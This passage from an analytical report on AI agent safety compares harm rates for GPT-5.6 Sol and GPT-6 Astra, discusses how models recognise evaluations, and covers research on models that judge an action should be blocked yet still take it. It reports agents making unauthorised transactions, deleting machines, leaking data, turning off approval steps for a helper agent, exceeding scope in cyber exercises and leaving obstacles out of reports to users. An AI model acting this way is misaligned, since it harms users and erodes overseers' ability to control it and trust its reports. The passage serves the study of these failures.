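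| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Leak of data | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Weakened security | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Disrupted service | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
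| Overall | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

In this test, the one-page policy reduced destructive actions as much as a new generation of model did. Without the policy, the rate of destructive actions was 2.9% for Sol and 0.0% for Astra. Adding it brought the rate to 0.0% for every model tested, including the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, which had both started at 2.4%.

On the other harms, switching from Sol to Astra made a bigger difference than adding the policy. The policy cut Sol's overall rate of harm by more than half, but Sol with the policy still caused harm more than twice as often as Astra without it. OpenAI changed much else between the two models, including the mix of pre-training data and the grading in reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from training Astra to be careful.

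Adding the policy lowered Astra's overall rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Its rates of leaks and disrupted services were slightly higher with the policy, though differences this small may be due to chance. Astra had probably already learned most of what the policy requires, and a rule about asking may not prevent many of its remaining errors. For example, an agent that confuses two similar files has no apparent reason to ask before attaching the wrong one.

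### What the zeros cover

Many irreversible outcomes, such as the disclosure of confidential data to outsiders, fall outside the category "destructive action". Even with the policy, Astra leaked data in 4.5% of tests, sent unauthorised messages to outsiders in 1.4%, and made unauthorised transactions in 4.3%, some of which a user may be unable to reverse. The training worked best against deletion, where the danger is often clear from the command itself, and less well where the danger depends on who will receive a file or whether the user meant to pay.

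A rate of 0.0% is also weaker evidence when it comes from fewer runs. The lowest nonzero rate OpenAI lists for any outcome is 0.2%, which implies at least 400 runs for that outcome. If destructive actions were also tested in 400 runs, seeing no failures would rule out only failure rates above about 0.75%.

The published rates also measure only harm, not how much of the work each agent finished. An agent that refuses to delete anything would score 0.0% for destructive actions. A second score like the one for GPT-5.6 would show whether Astra chose the right files to delete or just deleted fewer files.

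### From tests to ordinary work

These tests are designed to provoke mistakes, so mistakes are likely to be more common in them than in everyday use. To estimate the rates in ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had both Sol and Astra produce a new ending, with a language model simulating the tools. An automated monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means a reasonable user would not have expected the behaviour and would strongly object to it, as when an agent deletes cloud data without approval.

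Astra received 34 flags at level 3 (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither received any at level 4. If a company gave its agents 10,000 such tasks a day, it could expect about 6 serious incidents a day with Astra and 13 with Sol. Astra is clearly better, but the company would still have an incident every few hours, and some could be irreversible.

OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to models being too eager to finish and reading instructions too permissively, so that they treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. The deletion of the virtual machines fits this description well, because the user hadn't thought to forbid the agent from touching machines 5, 6 and 7.

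The flags cover many kinds of behaviour, and none of the four examples that OpenAI published for Astra involves deleted data. But one of them shows that a policy requiring an agent to ask before it acts may not cover other agents that it sets up. A user asked Astra to set up a helper agent that would run every hour, fix failing code checks and merge the fixes once they met certain conditions. Astra gave the helper access to every action available in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off the step that asked for approval of each action. It then published the helper and scheduled it to run.

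Simulation results are hard to interpret if the model can detect the simulation, because it may then behave well only because it is being tested, or carelessly because nothing real is at stake. Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, although a model may also detect a test without writing about it. OpenAI also had another model compare each original ending with Astra's simulated one and pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

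Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, was less successful at disguising its tests, which concerned deception and sabotage. It tested a near-final version of Astra and found signs that the model recognised a test in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. The same doubt applies to the workplace tests, which were also artificial.

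OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI found that the new model performed much like its predecessor on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents at work, but showed more signs of recognising tests. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because as models improve, tests become more misleading and the challenges become harder.

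Omitting these obstacles from a report can make a loss permanent. Many deletions are reversible until the system overwrites the disk space or the last backup expires. An agent that can't find the right machine might delete another and report only that the clean-up is complete. The user might have been able to recover the machine if told at once, but may not find out until a month later, when it's too late.

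### When a model judges correctly and acts anyway

Developers often try to make agents safer by getting them to recognise dangerous actions. This works only if recognising a danger affects what the model does. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this link in three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters: Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2.

The researchers wrote 240 scenarios about code repositories, data and access rights. In each, the model has a task, some facts and a choice of tools, and one possible action breaks a stated policy, such as a rule on keeping records or on who must approve a change. The main tests used cases in which the forbidden action would have worked, so the policy was the only reason to avoid it. The researchers presented every scenario in two ways, one asking the model to judge the action by answering ALLOW or BLOCK and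 the other asking it to choose what to do next.

In 16 of 60 scenarios held back for testing, Qwen correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it. Mistral did so in 35, and Gemma in all 60. Preference here is based on the probability the model gave each possible tool call, so these counts reflect leanings, not completed actions.

The models evidently still had information about whether an action was permitted when they turned from judging to acting, which counts against the explanation that they lose track of the policy. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal state while it was judging whether the action was permitted. They then applied the same classifier, unchanged, to the model's internal state while it was choosing an action. On kinds of policy not seen in training, the classifier scored 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and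 0.756 for Mistral, against 0.5 for chance. These scores come from the best layer of each model, so they somewhat overstate the classifier's performance.

The other explanation is that the model keeps the information but doesn't use it to choose an action. The researchers found which change to the internal state pushed the model's judgement towards BLOCK, and made the same change while it was choosing an action. They compared this with an equally large change derived from the choice of action itself. The change derived from judgement had 1.0% to 3.6% as much effect on the choice as the other change at the standard strength, and less than 11% at every strength they tried.

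They also put both steps into one conversation, with the judgement BLOCK first and the choice of action later. Strengthening the internal state behind the judgement affected the later choice no more than a random change of the same size did.

Judgements can still affect actions. In the combined conversation, the word BLOCK stayed in the text in every condition, so the experiment didn't test the most obvious way a judgement could affect an action, which is through the written verdict. In another test, the researchers replaced Mistral's internal state at the point of judgement with its state from a version of the scenario with the opposite policy. This hardly affected the choice of action when the written verdict stayed the same, but strongly affected it when the verdict changed too. A BLOCK that came from outside the model also strongly shifted the preferences of all three models.

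The text a model can read when it acts therefore seems to affect its actions more than the internal state that led to its judgement. This fits the success of the confirmation policy with GPT-5.6 and of the written evidence rule that Mao and colleagues tested, since both gave the model the relevant instruction in writing. It also suggests that training a model to answer questions about which actions are dangerous could change its actions very little. The Codex training avoided this problem by basing rewards on what the agent did with the user's edits, regardless of its judgements about them.

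The three models are far weaker than Astra, and Chen and colleagues changed the models' internal state at only one point in the text. But Astra has shown something similar. The UK's AI Security Institute gave it simulated cybersecurity exercises that were hard to solve without going beyond the agreed scope. In a set of runs that were especially likely to go wrong, Astra considered the scope in its written reasoning every time and often went beyond it anyway. A clear sentence in the instructions again made a large difference. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

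In the same exercises, Astra often tried to ask the user before acting (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), in some cases after recognising in its reasoning that they were automated. A confirmation policy therefore has to define what counts as approval and state that the lack of a reply does not. Astra also frequently considered that the exercise might be simulated, and the Institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

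If an agent's reasoning doesn't reliably predict its actions, a monitor should watch the actions too. OpenAI found that for many severe kinds of misbehaviour, a monitor would not need to see the model's reasoning to flag a highly destructive action. OpenAI's internal monitoring alerts people who can stop the work. This can limit the damage from an agent that deletes files over several hours, but a single command can delete a database before anyone reads the alert.

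### A constraint or a habit?

An agent with a real constraint on irreversible outcomes would avoid them even in unfamiliar situations and however much it stood to gain, whereas an agent with a learned habit would be less reliable in situations unlike those in its training.

GPT-5.6 Sol looks more like the second. It mishandled confirmation in about 2% of the financial tests in its system card. In the later workplace tests, it made unauthorised transactions 7.4% of the time with the policy and 38.0% without it. Its rate of destructive actions was 2.9%, but it damaged correct work in nearly half of its runs when Mao and colleagues falsely accused it. Some variation is expected because the tests differ in difficulty, but a firm constraint should not depend so heavily on whether a reminder is present or somebody has complained.

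The evidence on Astra is more favourable. OpenAI says its alignment tests include situations unlike those in training, and it built several of the tests after training finished. Astra improved on nearly every kind of harm in the workplace tests, and it received fewer serious flags on tasks that nobody had designed as tests. So it is unlikely to have only memorised a few dangerous commands.

OpenAI is also trying to teach Astra principles, not only particular cases. It had the model work through many varied examples of how to apply the principles in the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI hopes the model will develop judgement that carries over to new situations. A principle can cover a disaster that no example contains, but the model still learns the principle from examples, so developers have to measure how far beyond those examples the model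 can apply it.

This broad improvement is evidence that Astra works more carefully in general. It is much weaker evidence that Astra treats irreversible outcomes differently from other outcomes, because the improvement extends to easily repaired harms and some irreparable harms remain. Similarly, the older models in AgentAbstain took no more care over tasks that would change something than over tasks that would not.

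This reading may be wrong, because an agent with a firm rule against irreversible harm could still leak a confidential file if it did not realise that the file was confidential or that the recipient was an outsider. The published rates do not separate such misunderstandings from failures caused by the lack of a firm rule, so they cannot rule this out.

Developers could test whether an agent responds to irreversibility or is merely wary of deletion by giving it pairs of tasks that differ only in whether a loss would be permanent. In one version, the agent can finish quickly by deleting a folder that has a tested backup. In the other, the backup has failed, and the agent has seen the message reporting the failure. An agent that responds to irreversibility would delete the first folder and ask about the second, while one that is merely wary of deletion would treat both alike. Developers could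 then make the task more urgent or more valuable to find out whether the agent stops asking once the reward is high enough.
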